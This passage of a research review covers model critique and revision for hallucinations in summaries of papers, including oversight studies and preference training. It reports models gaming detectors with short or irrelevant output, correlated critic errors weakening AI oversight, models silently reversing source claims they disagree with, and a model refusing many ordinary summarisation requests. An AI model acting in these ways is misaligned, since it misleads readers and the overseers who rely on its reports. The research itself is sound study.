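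Open questions would still be easy to try on summaries. The question could be what Propper's abstract reports about fundholders' waiting times, rather than whether it supports the claim that fundholders secured shorter waits. The program could then compare the answer with the summary. This might help with a critic that accepts too many unsupported claims. But GPT-4's more obvious fault in the 2023 audit was rejecting sound claims, and it isn't clear that open questions would help with that.

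Chain-of-Verification is also limited because it checks claims without a source. Llama answered about 70% of individual questions correctly, much better than it did on lists, but it could still confirm a mistake if its memory was wrong. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this criticism about specialised fields such as engineering. The criticism applies much less to summaries of papers, because the critic can look at the abstract.

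### A later test with three judges

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) gave the same repaired texts to the critic and to two other judges. They used RAGTruth, a human-labelled collection of summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data that does not include summaries of scientific papers.

A detector selected 916 texts that seemed to contain hallucinations. A program split them into 7,926 claims, and Qwen 2.5 32B, acting as the critic, rejected 3,014. The researchers compared several repairs, including deleting each rejected claim and having a smaller Qwen model rewrite it. In one case, according to the source, a woman could be sentenced to 15 years in prison, and the summary added that she had been arrested on March 26. Deletion removed the whole claim, while rewriting kept the supported part: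 "She could face 15 years in prison."

The table shows the share of texts in which each judge found at least one hallucination.

| Judge | Before repair | After rewriting | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B (also the critic) | 93.6% | 65.2% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 70.5% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 97.7% | 95.0% |

The measured improvement was again largest when Qwen judged the rewrites that followed its own criticism. The hallucination rate fell by 28.4 percentage points with Qwen as the judge and by 20.9 with Llama. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore remained when the judge changed, a far better result than ChatGPT's in 2023. The fall was tiny with Gemma as the judge, but this is weak evidence because Gemma flagged nearly everything, including 97.7% of the texts that people had labelled free of hallucinations.

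Llama was not a good judge either. It passed only 21.6% of the texts that people had labelled clean, and Qwen passed only 25.6%. The results from all three judges showed that repair helped and that deletion removed more hallucinations than rewriting. This consistency is more convincing than any of the percentages.

Unlike the 2023 procedure, this one also checked each rewritten claim before accepting it. A rewrite had to contain no numbers, dates or names missing from the source, and it had to pass a second check by Qwen. Of the 1,686 rewrites the smaller model proposed, 913 passed. When a rewrite failed, the program tried a passage from the source instead, and deleted the claim if that failed too. These checks may be why the improvement held up with Llama as the judge. But the second Qwen check also selected for text that Qwen rates well, so Qwen's own figure probably overstates the benefit.

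On the 204 summaries, the rate Qwen measured fell from 88.7% to 47.5% after rewriting, a larger fall than on the whole collection. Mulakkayala and colleagues don't give the other judges' results for summaries alone.

### Claim checking in literature-synthesis systems

Many systems that search the literature and write a review now check claims in some way. *LitSumm*, which summarises research on RNA molecules that don't code for proteins, has a stage that looks for inaccurate statements and revises them. *VerifAI* (2026), a biomedical search engine, uses a separate classifier trained on human-labelled scientific claims. A system's overall score doesn't show how much the check contributes, so a better test is to remove the check and run the system again.

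*PANINI-DR* (2026) reports the clearest gains. It describes a system that researches a question in stages and checks each finding before using it in the next. With the check, the system's score rose from 57.3% to 73.3% on 150 questions from one benchmark and from 69.5% to 79.5% on 200 questions from another. These are the benchmarks' official scores, so the system couldn't raise them just by satisfying its own checker. However, the check also prompted further research, and the system processed more than twice as much text on the first benchmark and more than three times as much on the second. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra searching, which a model doesn't do when it revises a summary of eight fixed abstracts.

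*VeriCite* (2025), by contrast, found that removing the check from a system that answers questions with citations made the citations much worse but barely changed whether the answers were correct. The system could apparently give the right answer and cite the wrong passage. That may not matter to a reader who only wants a fact, but in a summary of papers the citation is part of the claim.

The choice of critic mattered too. The combined score for citation quality was 80 when the critic was a small classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another, 79 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and 73 with the general model Llama 3 8B. So a critic doesn't have to be a large model, although a classifier may have an advantage if a similar classifier calculates the score.

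Two other tests are less informative. *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (2025) reports that, in a test on only five topics, a review-and-refine stage raised citation recall (usually the share of statements that their citations support) from 0.71 to 0.77. Giving the writer structured notes on each paper instead of its abstract raised recall more, from 0.59 to 0.71, so better input may help more than later criticism.

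*Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) reports that removing a system's checker made its citations and facts much less accurate. Without the checker, 32 of 100 tasks also failed before producing a report, and the comparison covers only the 68 that finished. Those may have been the easier tasks, so the comparison may understate the checker's value.

Only one of these removal tests started from given papers, as a summary does. *OmniPresent* (2026) describes a system that turns a paper into slides, a poster and a webpage, then compares their claims with evidence from the paper and repairs them. Removing this step from a version running on Gemini 3 Flash lowered both factual accuracy and the share of questions that could be answered correctly from the material. The step also looks for important findings missing from the material, so the drop in correct answers may have little to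 do with hallucinations.

Even when claims are criticised one at a time, the critic can still also be the judge. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a study of Chinese legal reports, a model revised its reports after automated checks of whether each source existed, whether the report described it accurately and whether it supported the claim. The reports' trust score rose from 0.74 to 0.89, but that score depends on the same three checks, so the model had received detailed feedback on how to raise it. The revised reports also lost some of their supporting evidence.

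*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, concludes that checking individual statements still isn't reliable enough to use without supervision. Goo and colleagues designed their checker for scientific answers with this in mind. When a claim is doubtful, the checker first looks for another supplied passage that might support it, rather than rewriting or deleting the claim. If the checker accepts that passage, it changes the citation.

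In one case, a model wrote that certain attacks can identify leaks of sensitive information, but cited a passage that mentioned only that the training data might be sensitive. The program moved the citation to another passage, about measuring such leaks. This kind of repair leaves the sentence unchanged, so it can't introduce a new factual error. It would suit a summary that credits a real finding to the wrong paper. On questions about research papers, a simple word-matching search put the right passage first 69% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing.

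If no passage supports the claim, the program marks the citation as unverified and leaves it for a person. Goo and colleagues also let the user choose what share of unsupported citations the program should catch. Suppose people have labelled 99 unsupported citations, and the user wants to catch 90%. The program ranks the checker's scores for those 99 from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as its threshold. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall anywhere in that ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below the threshold. This holds only if the new errors resemble the labelled ones, and in the SciFact test they did not.

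The program could rarely fix a citation by switching it to a different passage, because most of the claims it correctly flagged in real answers had no support in any of the supplied passages.

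## Which errors do critics miss or invent, and what does revision cost?

Criticism and revision can fail because the critic misses an unsupported claim, flags a supported one, or correctly flags a problem that the writer then handles badly. Comparing the number of hallucinations before and after revision doesn't show which of these happened.

### Missed errors

The evidence on whether leading models accept false claims too easily is mixed, even within a single study. In *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) tested thirteen models, all since overtaken, on writing short briefs for policymakers from scientific papers and on checking claims against the papers. They write that the strongest models tend to accept plausible-sounding claims and often label overstated ones as fully supported, but their own error counts contradict this for most of those models. The table shows six of the thirteen.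 "Findings" are claims about a paper's results, and "implications" are claims about what it means for policy.

| Model | False findings accepted | True findings rejected | False implications accepted | True implications rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.2% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.0% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Mistral Large | 1.0% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 16.2% |
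| Gemma 3 27B | 2.1% | 1.4% | 8.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.0% | 1.9% | 18.3% | 2.9% |

Only the two smallest models in the table accepted false claims more often than they rejected true ones. The larger models were, if anything, too strict. However, every false claim in these tasks contradicts the paper. Many hallucinations in summaries instead add claims that the paper doesn't make or overstate its findings, and a critic that reliably catches contradictions could still miss those.

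The miss rate also depends on which model writes the false claims. GPT-4o correctly classified 98.6% of the claims about findings when OpenAI's o3 wrote them, but 86.9% when DeepSeek-R1 did. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 89.0% with the same change.

Models did much worse on a third task, which used claims about health and science from existing collections. GPT-4o got about 60% right, while two people got 84% and 92% right on a sample of 25. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the models' mistakes came from accepting false claims. Some of the claims come from SciFact, and GPT-4o rejected more than half of SciFact's supported claims in an earlier test, so wrongly rejecting supported claims may explain much of the low score.

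I know of no direct count of how often critics miss overstated scope in summaries.

The closest evidence comes from James and colleagues, who had models score how overstated claims in machine-learning papers were. When the models also saw a peer reviewer's comments, 51% of the scores rose and 33% fell, and the average rose by only 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reviews mostly raised the scores of claims that had seemed acceptable or borderline, so the models may have missed some exaggeration that experts noticed. But a review covers a whole paper and may not mention the claim being scored.

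A critic may also detect a flaw that it can't describe. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write summaries, judge whether a summary had flaws, and point the flaws out. The models seemed to recognise some poor summaries whose flaws they couldn't put into words, and the gap between recognising and describing flaws did not clearly shrink in larger models. These models are long out of date, but the result is a reason to record the probability a critic assigns to a summary being flawed, as well as its written critique.

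### Shared blind spots

If a model misreads an abstract while writing a summary, it may misread it again while checking. It may also be able to recognise an error but fail to look for it in its own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests the second problem by comparing how models respond to the same error in their own answer and in text from someone else. The shortfall in corrections when the error was in the model's own answer, called the "blind spot", was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5% for fourteen open models, and reports that adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models could evidently recognise many of these errors when prompted to check.

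Factored critique may avoid this problem because it puts each sentence in a new prompt that doesn't identify the writer. But a new prompt won't help if the model misunderstands the abstract the same way each time.

Using a different model as the critic might help with that, but two models can also make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

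share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the writer accepts 10% of false claims and the critic accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5%. If the writer also accepts every false claim that the critic accepts, both accept 5%.

For a summary, the important figure is the share of the writer's errors that the critic misses, calculated by dividing the shared errors by the writer's 10%. A critic that accepts one false claim in twenty would miss 5% of the writer's errors if the two models' errors were independent. It would miss 29% with a correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues found for models from the same family, and 22% with a correlation of 0.26, their average for different families.

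These correlations come from fifteen open models that judged fixed statements, such as claims about which of two numbers is larger. The researchers used simple classifiers to read the judgements from the models' internal activity. Errors may be more strongly correlated when one model checks text that another has written.

Choosing a critic from another family made little difference in the study. Both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same one. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the critic's accuracy matters more than who developed it.

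A more accurate critic should miss fewer errors overall, but the errors it does miss are more likely to be ones that a strong writer also makes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their abilities improved.

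Asking a critic about a claim and its opposite can reveal some of these errors without human labels. An abstract can't support both "pupils slept longer" and "pupils slept less", so a critic that accepts both must be wrong about at least one. Gorbett and colleagues could expose between 30% and 78% of shared errors in the models' text answers this way. But the method would miss many hallucinations in summaries, because a critic that wrongly accepts "fundholders secured shorter waits" will probably reject "fundholders secured longer waits", and its answers will look consistent.

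A critic may also be lenient because it prefers its own writing. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compared each model's ratings of its own summaries with other models' ratings of the same summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries higher than the other models did, but Llama 3.1 70B rated its own lower. A model that underrates its own work may instead report errors that aren't there.

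### False alarms

About a third of GPT-4's flags in the 2023 audit were wrong, and acting on a wrong flag can make a summary worse. Suppose a summary correctly states that Okafor (2018) found pupils slept about 20 minutes longer after their school moved its first lesson, and the critic wrongly objects that the abstract gives no figure. The writer might delete the sentence, leaving out the paper's main finding. It might write that pupils "may have slept somewhat longer", which is vaguer and more doubtful than the abstract. Or it might write that Okafor did not measure the gain, which is false.

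Only the last of these is clearly a new hallucination. Deletion and needless hedging make the summary less useful, but a judge that checks only for unsupported claims won't penalise either.

Critics that find more real errors also tend to invent more. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in code. Longer critiques were more likely to identify a particular bug, but also more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints.

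To control the trade-off between finding more bugs and raising fewer false objections, the researchers had CriticGPT generate 28 critiques of each piece of code. A program scored each critique for quality, added a bonus for each passage it criticised, and chose the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques with more false objections. Without this search, CriticGPT was more precise but missed more bugs.

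The best balance between missed errors and false objections depends on who acts on the critique. A writer model that must address every point, as in the 2023 study, needs a more precise critic than a person does, because a person can ignore false objections.

### When the revision goes wrong

A revision can also mishandle a valid objection. For example, GPT-4 flagged only the added inference about healthcare costs in the sentence about Giuntella (2015). A good revision would remove that inference and keep the finding. Deleting the whole sentence would also resolve the objection, but it would remove an accurate result.

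Saunders and colleagues found that larger models could use critiques to improve their summaries, while small models gained little or nothing. The small models did especially badly when they had to revise every summary, including those they would otherwise have left alone. This supports factored critique's rule of leaving a summary unchanged if the critic finds no fault.

Even for the large models, revising with a critique beat directly asking for a better summary only when the program generated several critiques and used the one the model rated most helpful. Generating eight direct rewrites and keeping the best may have worked even better. Some of the benefit attributed to criticism may therefore come from choosing among several attempts.

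Repeated critique and revision can fix errors that remain after the first round. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) reports that several rounds of editing made summaries significantly more faithful than one. It also notes that an earlier self-refining system often failed because its feedback was wrong. When feedback is unreliable, each extra round can introduce errors into correct sentences.

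The wording of the revision request may also matter. Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made some models' summaries broader, so a model told to revise for accuracy could correct one error and introduce an overgeneralisation.

### Lost content

A shorter summary has fewer places for errors, so even random deletions can lower the hallucination count. Suppose a draft has 15 claims, five of them unsupported. The critic flags six claims, four of them correctly, which is the same precision as in the 2023 audit. The table compares three ways to revise the draft.

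| Version | Claims | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 15 | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Six claims deleted at random (average) | 9 | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| Six flagged claims deleted | 9 | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| Six flagged claims rewritten faithfully | 15 | 1 | 14 | 7% |

Removing claims can reduce the number of hallucinations per summary without making the remaining claims more reliable. Deleting claims at random, for example, reduces the number by 40%. Deleting the flagged claims leaves as many hallucinations as rewriting them, but it leaves eight supported claims instead of fourteen.

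Reporting the share of claims that are unsupported exposes random deletion, but a study also has to count the supported claims to show how much useful content was lost.

Better checking can reduce the number of supported facts lost in revision. In the test on biographies, the factored version of Chain-of-Verification lost about 1.8 supported facts per biography, but adding an explicit comparison with the draft cut the loss to about 0.5.

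Revision can add content too. In *LLM-ReSum*, the feedback also covered completeness, and people nearly always preferred the revised summary's coverage. The effect on length depends on what the critic checks for, since a critic that checks only for unsupported claims is unlikely to flag a missing finding.

Automatic similarity scores may not fall when a summary loses content. Wu and colleagues compared a model's policy brief about central banks and climate risk with an expert's version using BERTScore, which measures how close the words of two texts are in meaning. The full brief scored 0.864. After they deleted its sections on methods and policy implications, about half of the content, the score rose slightly to 0.869. The title alone scored 0.826. These results come from a single example. Checking a summary against a list of the findings it should include would be a better test.

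### Critiques as help for human checkers

False alarms do less harm if a person reviews the critique before anyone changes the summary. People also need help to find errors. George and Stuhlmüller's non-expert contractors agreed only 38% of the time on which claims were unsupported. The people who checked GPT-4's verdicts missed over half of the true hallucinations until they read its critiques.

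Saunders and colleagues tested this kind of help in a controlled experiment. They asked people to find as many flaws as possible in model-written and human-written summaries of stories and articles. Some of the human-written summaries contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Half of the assignments came with eight critiques from a model, which the checkers could accept, edit or ignore.

With the critiques, people found about 50% more flaws overall. They found the hidden flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help, so they still missed them more than half the time. The share of their objections that the summary's author considered valid hardly changed (71% with help and 73% without). But because they made more objections, the number of invalid ones probably rose.

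Most of the model's critiques were about missing content, and reported inaccuracies increased by less than the headline gain of 50%. That figure therefore overstates how much the critiques helped people find hallucinations.

The later study of code found a similar benefit when McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience. CriticGPT caught more of the bugs that other contractors had planted, and on code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than the contractors did.

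Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false objections. They often removed its comments but less often added their own, so they helped mainly by filtering out its false objections and less by finding errors it had missed.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who could see the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In the other 76%, the reviewer did not confirm a serious problem. Without critiques, a second person gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The 24% and 6% aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and the critique may have swayed the reviewer.

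### Scalable oversight

These experiments belong to research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. Developers often train models on human ratings, and George and Stuhlmüller warn that raters without specialist knowledge could teach a model to write compelling summaries that the literature doesn't support. Breaking a summary into claims is one possible remedy, since people and weaker models may be able to check a single claim even when they can't assess the whole summary.

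More recent studies show that the form of assistance matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) examined 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of them correctly. The researchers kept its verdict when it was confident and gave the other 280 sentences to people. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found.

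Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the search results and quotations was less helpful. Checkers who saw everything were more accurate than unaided checkers when the AI was right, but less accurate when it was wrong. Those who saw only the search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. The benefit disappeared as the checkers gained experience, and by then showing them verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate overall.

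This suggests showing a checker of paper summaries the relevant passage of the abstract before the critic's verdict. George and Stuhlmüller's critiques contain both a verdict and reasoning, the combination that led to over-reliance in the fact-checking study. But that study checked facts against the web, and nobody appears to have compared these forms of help on summaries of papers.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem on a wider range of tasks, from checking facts to spotting unsafe actions by AI agents. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Without help, groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but the groups and Sonnet often failed on different items. The correlation between people's errors and the models' errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between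 Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. A human checker may therefore catch errors that a second model would share with the first.

This advantage was smaller when people had assistance. On items that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% when a model offered them up to three possible answers with reasons. When Gemini instead divided the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about, people's accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong was 21.8%, down from 36.2%. Overall accuracy changed by about two points or less, so these losses weren't visible in the average. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't prove the assistance caused the difference.

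The results may differ from those of Saunders and colleagues because a critique gives people a reason to doubt the text, while a proposed answer gives them a reason to accept it. A critic of summaries can have both effects. An objection draws the checker's attention to a claim, but the lack of one may reassure the checker about a claim the critic has wrongly passed. Checkers could guard against this by comparing some of the passed claims with the abstracts before seeing the critic's verdicts.

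## Can a model be trained on critiques so that it hallucinates less in the first place?

George and Stuhlmüller ended their 2023 study with a proposal they had not tested. A developer could train a model further (fine-tune it) on its own revised summaries so that its first drafts come out more like the revisions, then revise the new drafts and train it again. The first rounds would remove the worst errors, and later rounds the subtler ones.

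Later studies tried a single round of a similar training method on small open models. It reduced hallucinations more than revising each summary at the time of use did. But none of these studies used research papers, and the same method can also teach a model to misreport its sources.

### How preference learning works

Fine-tuning on revised summaries shows a model only good examples. Preference learning also shows it bad ones, in four steps:

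1. The model writes a draft summary of a source.
2. A critic finds unsupported claims, and the model revises the draft.
3. A program stores the two versions as a pair, with the revision labelled "chosen" and the draft "rejected".
4. Training adjusts the model to make the chosen version more probable relative to the rejected one.

The usual method for the last step is direct preference optimisation (DPO). At Apple, Hu, Koppula and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Self Critique and Refinement for Faithful LLM Summarization*, used a version that maximises the average of this quantity over all pairs:

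log σ( β log [πθ(c|x) / π(c|x)] − β log [πθ(r|x) / π(r|x)] ) + α log πθ(c|x)

x is the source, c the chosen summary and r the rejected one. π(c|x) is the probability that the original model writes c given x, and πθ(c|x) is the same probability for the model in training, whose adjustable parameters are θ. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β scales the comparison with the original model, and α sets the weight of the last term.

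Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and σ(0) is 0.5. Suppose training doubles the probability of the revision and halves that of the draft. If β is 1, the value inside σ becomes log 2 − log ½ = log 4, and σ rises to 0.8. It would also rise if both summaries became less probable, as long as the draft's probability fell by a larger factor. The last term counteracts this by rewarding a high probability for the revision itself.

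### Training on a model's own critiques

Hu and colleagues call their method SCRPO, short for Self Critique and Refinement-based Preference Optimization. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did everything except the final evaluation. It wrote one-sentence summaries of 10,000 news articles each from XSum and CNN/DailyMail, and of 10,000 chat conversations between friends and family from SAMSum.

For each text, the model wrote several drafts, listed the facts in each, checked them against the source and revised any draft with unsupported facts. The rejected summary was the draft with the largest share of unsupported facts. The chosen summary was the revision of the flawed draft with the smallest share, so the two summaries usually came from different drafts. Pairing a draft with its own revision instead raised faithfulness scores further but lowered coherence and relevance scores.

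The table shows scores from MiniCheck, a separate model that checks whether a source supports a text. Higher is better.

| Version | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.701 | 0.715 | 0.437 |
| Revision at the time of use | 0.722 | 0.746 | 0.470 |
| Preference training on the best and worst drafts, no revision | 0.738 | 0.752 | 0.487 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries only | 0.735 | 0.763 | 0.498 |
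| SCRPO | 0.761 | 0.806 | 0.523 |

SCRPO raised the score by two and a half to three times as much as revising summaries at the time of use did. GPT-4, the second judge, also rated SCRPO's summaries the most faithful in all three collections.

Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries is the closest test of the 2023 proposal. One round of this fine-tuning scored better on MiniCheck than revising summaries at the time of use, and adding the rejected drafts to the training worked better still. Training on the best and worst drafts without any revision still gave 41% to 62% of SCRPO's gain.

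Training a model on its critiques can reduce hallucinations more than using those critiques to revise its summaries. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because training combines the model's knowledge across thousands of documents, whereas revision deals with each summary alone. If the critic catches only half the errors of a certain kind, revision leaves the other half in place, but training can still make that kind of error less likely in every summary.

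In one example, a Mexican minister claimed to have 17 of the 18 votes he needed to lead the Organization of American States, which has 34 members. The original model wrote that he had the support of "17 out of 18 member states", and the error remained after revision. The SCRPO model wrote "17 of the 18 votes needed".

That phrase comes straight from the article, so some of the gain may have come from copying more of the source. Hu and colleagues don't report how much of the summaries was copied.

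People compared SCRPO's summaries of 80 XSum articles with the original model's. They found SCRPO's more faithful in 24% of cases and the original's in 1%, and called the rest a tie. A pair counted as a tie even if both summaries had errors, so this test could miss partial improvements. The result supports the claim that training helped, but people did not compare SCRPO with revision at the time of use. The evidence for SCRPO's advantage over revision comes only from the automatic judges.

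The method also needs a reasonably capable model. Versions of Qwen with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters improved on XSum, but those with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion became much less faithful, presumably because their critiques were too poor to learn from.

The gains may not carry over to summaries of academic papers. Training on CNN/DailyMail helped with XSum even more than training on XSum itself (0.793), but both datasets contain news. When Hu and colleagues trained the model on XSum and tested it on conversations, it scored 0.471, nearly the same as revision at the time of use. Training on one-sentence summaries of news stories also doesn't train a model to keep eight papers' findings apart.

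### Training with a separate detector

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (May 2026) used a training signal from outside the model. The task was to turn a doctor's account of a hospital stay into a plain-language summary for the patient. A detector marked suspect passages in each draft, and Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model, revised them. The researchers then used the drafts and revisions as preference pairs.

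The researchers tried two detectors. MedCat links medical terms in the source and the summary to standard vocabularies, and flags those in the summary that the source doesn't support. MedAlign is a prompt based on guidelines for labelling errors. For the final count, two clinicians who didn't know which system had written each summary marked the errors independently and then settled their disagreements.

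| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Unsupported additions | Contradictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision with MedCat | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revision with MedAlign | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Preference training on MedCat pairs | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Revision without a detector gave no overall benefit, as with free-form critique in 2023. Revision with a detector did better, and preference training roughly halved the original number of errors. The clinicians also rated the trained model's summaries as more relevant than the original model's (3.90 versus 3.23), so the trained model did not avoid errors simply by leaving out important content.

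These error counts are small. The study doesn't state how many summaries the clinicians checked, but their average ratings all fit multiples of one-fortieth, which is what two clinicians rating 20 summaries each would produce. If the errors were independent, the fall from 29 to 15 would be just large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. The difference between 31 errors without a detector and 22 with one could easily be due to chance.

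Fine-tuning on summaries written by clinicians nearly doubled the errors. Clinicians know things about a patient that aren't in the account the model receives, so a model that imitates them learns to add details that aren't in its input. Summaries written by scientists could cause the same problem if the scientists had read the full papers and the model receives only abstracts.

A separate detector doesn't necessarily share the writer's misreadings, but it can miss other errors. The trained model made a third as many unsupported additions as the original but just as many contradictions. MedCat may be why contradictions didn't fall. If the source says that doctors started aspirin and the summary says they stopped it, the same drug appears in both, so a program that matches terms may not flag the error. Revision with MedCat did cut contradictions to one, perhaps because the prompt also asked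 Llama to make the whole draft consistent with the source, but the model trained on the resulting pairs didn't retain that improvement.

### Learning to satisfy the detector

Any training signal of this kind rewards summaries that pass the detector, and those may not be faithful. In the invented example about sleep and school, a model could pass the detector by writing that Okafor studied sleep and leaving out the result.

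Something similar has happened in training for factual answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that rewarding the share of correct claims tends to make answers shorter and less detailed, and that rewarding detail as well can produce answers that are accurate but beside the point. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that, in biographies, one method's reward rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims, even though the reward included a term for relevance. Other rewards were higher for short answers or a particular format, and different rewards gave their highest scores to different answers.

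Requiring several detectors to agree can reduce labelling errors. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) scored pairs of similarly worded summaries with two metrics that need little compute and discarded every pair on which the metrics disagreed. If, for example, each metric scores the wrong summary higher 20% of the time, independently of the other, both are right about 64% of pairs and both wrong about 4%, so about 6% of the remaining pairs are mislabelled. The benefit is smaller if the metrics tend to be wrong about the same pairs. Using similarly worded summaries also makes the model less likely to learn a preference for a style or length.

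Another remedy is to reward completeness as well as faithfulness, so that a summary would lose credit for omitting the main finding. Song, Yun and colleagues trained models on feedback about faithfulness, completeness and conciseness in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, and found that detailed feedback on several qualities worked best.

Testing with a different judge can expose a model that has only learned to score well on the detector used in training. All three summarisation studies with results on faithfulness did this. Hu and colleagues used MiniCheck, GPT-4 and people, and the clinical study used clinicians. Ye and colleagues trained with SBERTScore and SummaC, then tested with AlignScore, FactCC and ChatGPT. They report consistent gains on news articles and Reddit posts. But SummaC and AlignScore both check whether the source implies the summary, so a model that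 learns to get undeserved high scores on one may also get them on the other. The clinicians' count is the best safeguard against this problem, even though it is small.

The detector's weaknesses would matter more if training were repeated over several rounds, as George and Stuhlmüller envisaged. *TrueBrief* (2026) reports that models trained on preference pairs were good at detecting their own hallucinations, but that larger models were worse at it than smaller ones. It suggests that more faithful models make errors that are harder to detect, even for the models themselves. If so, each round would make the remaining errors harder for the critic to find, and training could stop helping long before the errors were eliminated.

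### Training that makes models correct their sources

Developers already use preference learning widely, mainly to make models helpful and safe. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026), Zahraei, Singh and colleagues found that this training can make a model change claims it disagrees with when summarising them.

The researchers wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair were identical except for the claim. One might conclude that babies should sleep on their backs, and the other on their stomachs. The researchers asked 22 model versions for a one-sentence summary of each document. They measured how far a model's own beliefs interfere by the difference in how faithfully it summarized claims it agrees with and claims it disagrees with.

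Qwen 2.5 32B judged whether the summaries were faithful. On a sample of 100, its verdicts all matched the majority view of five people. The table gives the percentage of faithful summaries for some of the models.

| Model | Claims it agrees with | Claims it disagrees with | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1 | 89.9 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7 | 69.6 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 70B before DPO | 97.1 | 92.9 | 4.2 |
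| Tulu 3 70B after DPO | 96.7 | 65.5 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1 | 78.6 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0 | 66.7 | 32.3 |

Every model had a gap, and larger models usually had larger ones. Some summaries softened the claim, such as by changing "confirmed" to "claims". Others reversed what the document stated without indicating the change. On health misinformation, false science and social stereotypes, Tulu reversed the claim in 6% of summaries before DPO and 47% after it. Without the standard opening instruction "You are a helpful assistant", the rate after DPO was only 27%, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

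Claude Sonnet openly refused to summarise 47% of the documents in those categories and reversed the claim in only about 1%. Refusals, which account for more than half of its unfaithful responses, are inconvenient but don't mislead the reader about the source.

A summary that silently corrects a document's claim is unfaithful even when the correction is true. The reader asked what the document claims, and may need to know that it makes a false claim to reject it, rebut it or leave it out of a review. If a paper concludes that babies should sleep on their stomachs and the summary reports the opposite, the reader will think a dangerous paper gives sound advice. The corrected sentence is also a hallucination by the strict definition, although Zahraei and colleagues use that word only for invented content. They count a summary as faithful if it reports the claim and then adds a clearly separate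 note that the claim may be wrong.

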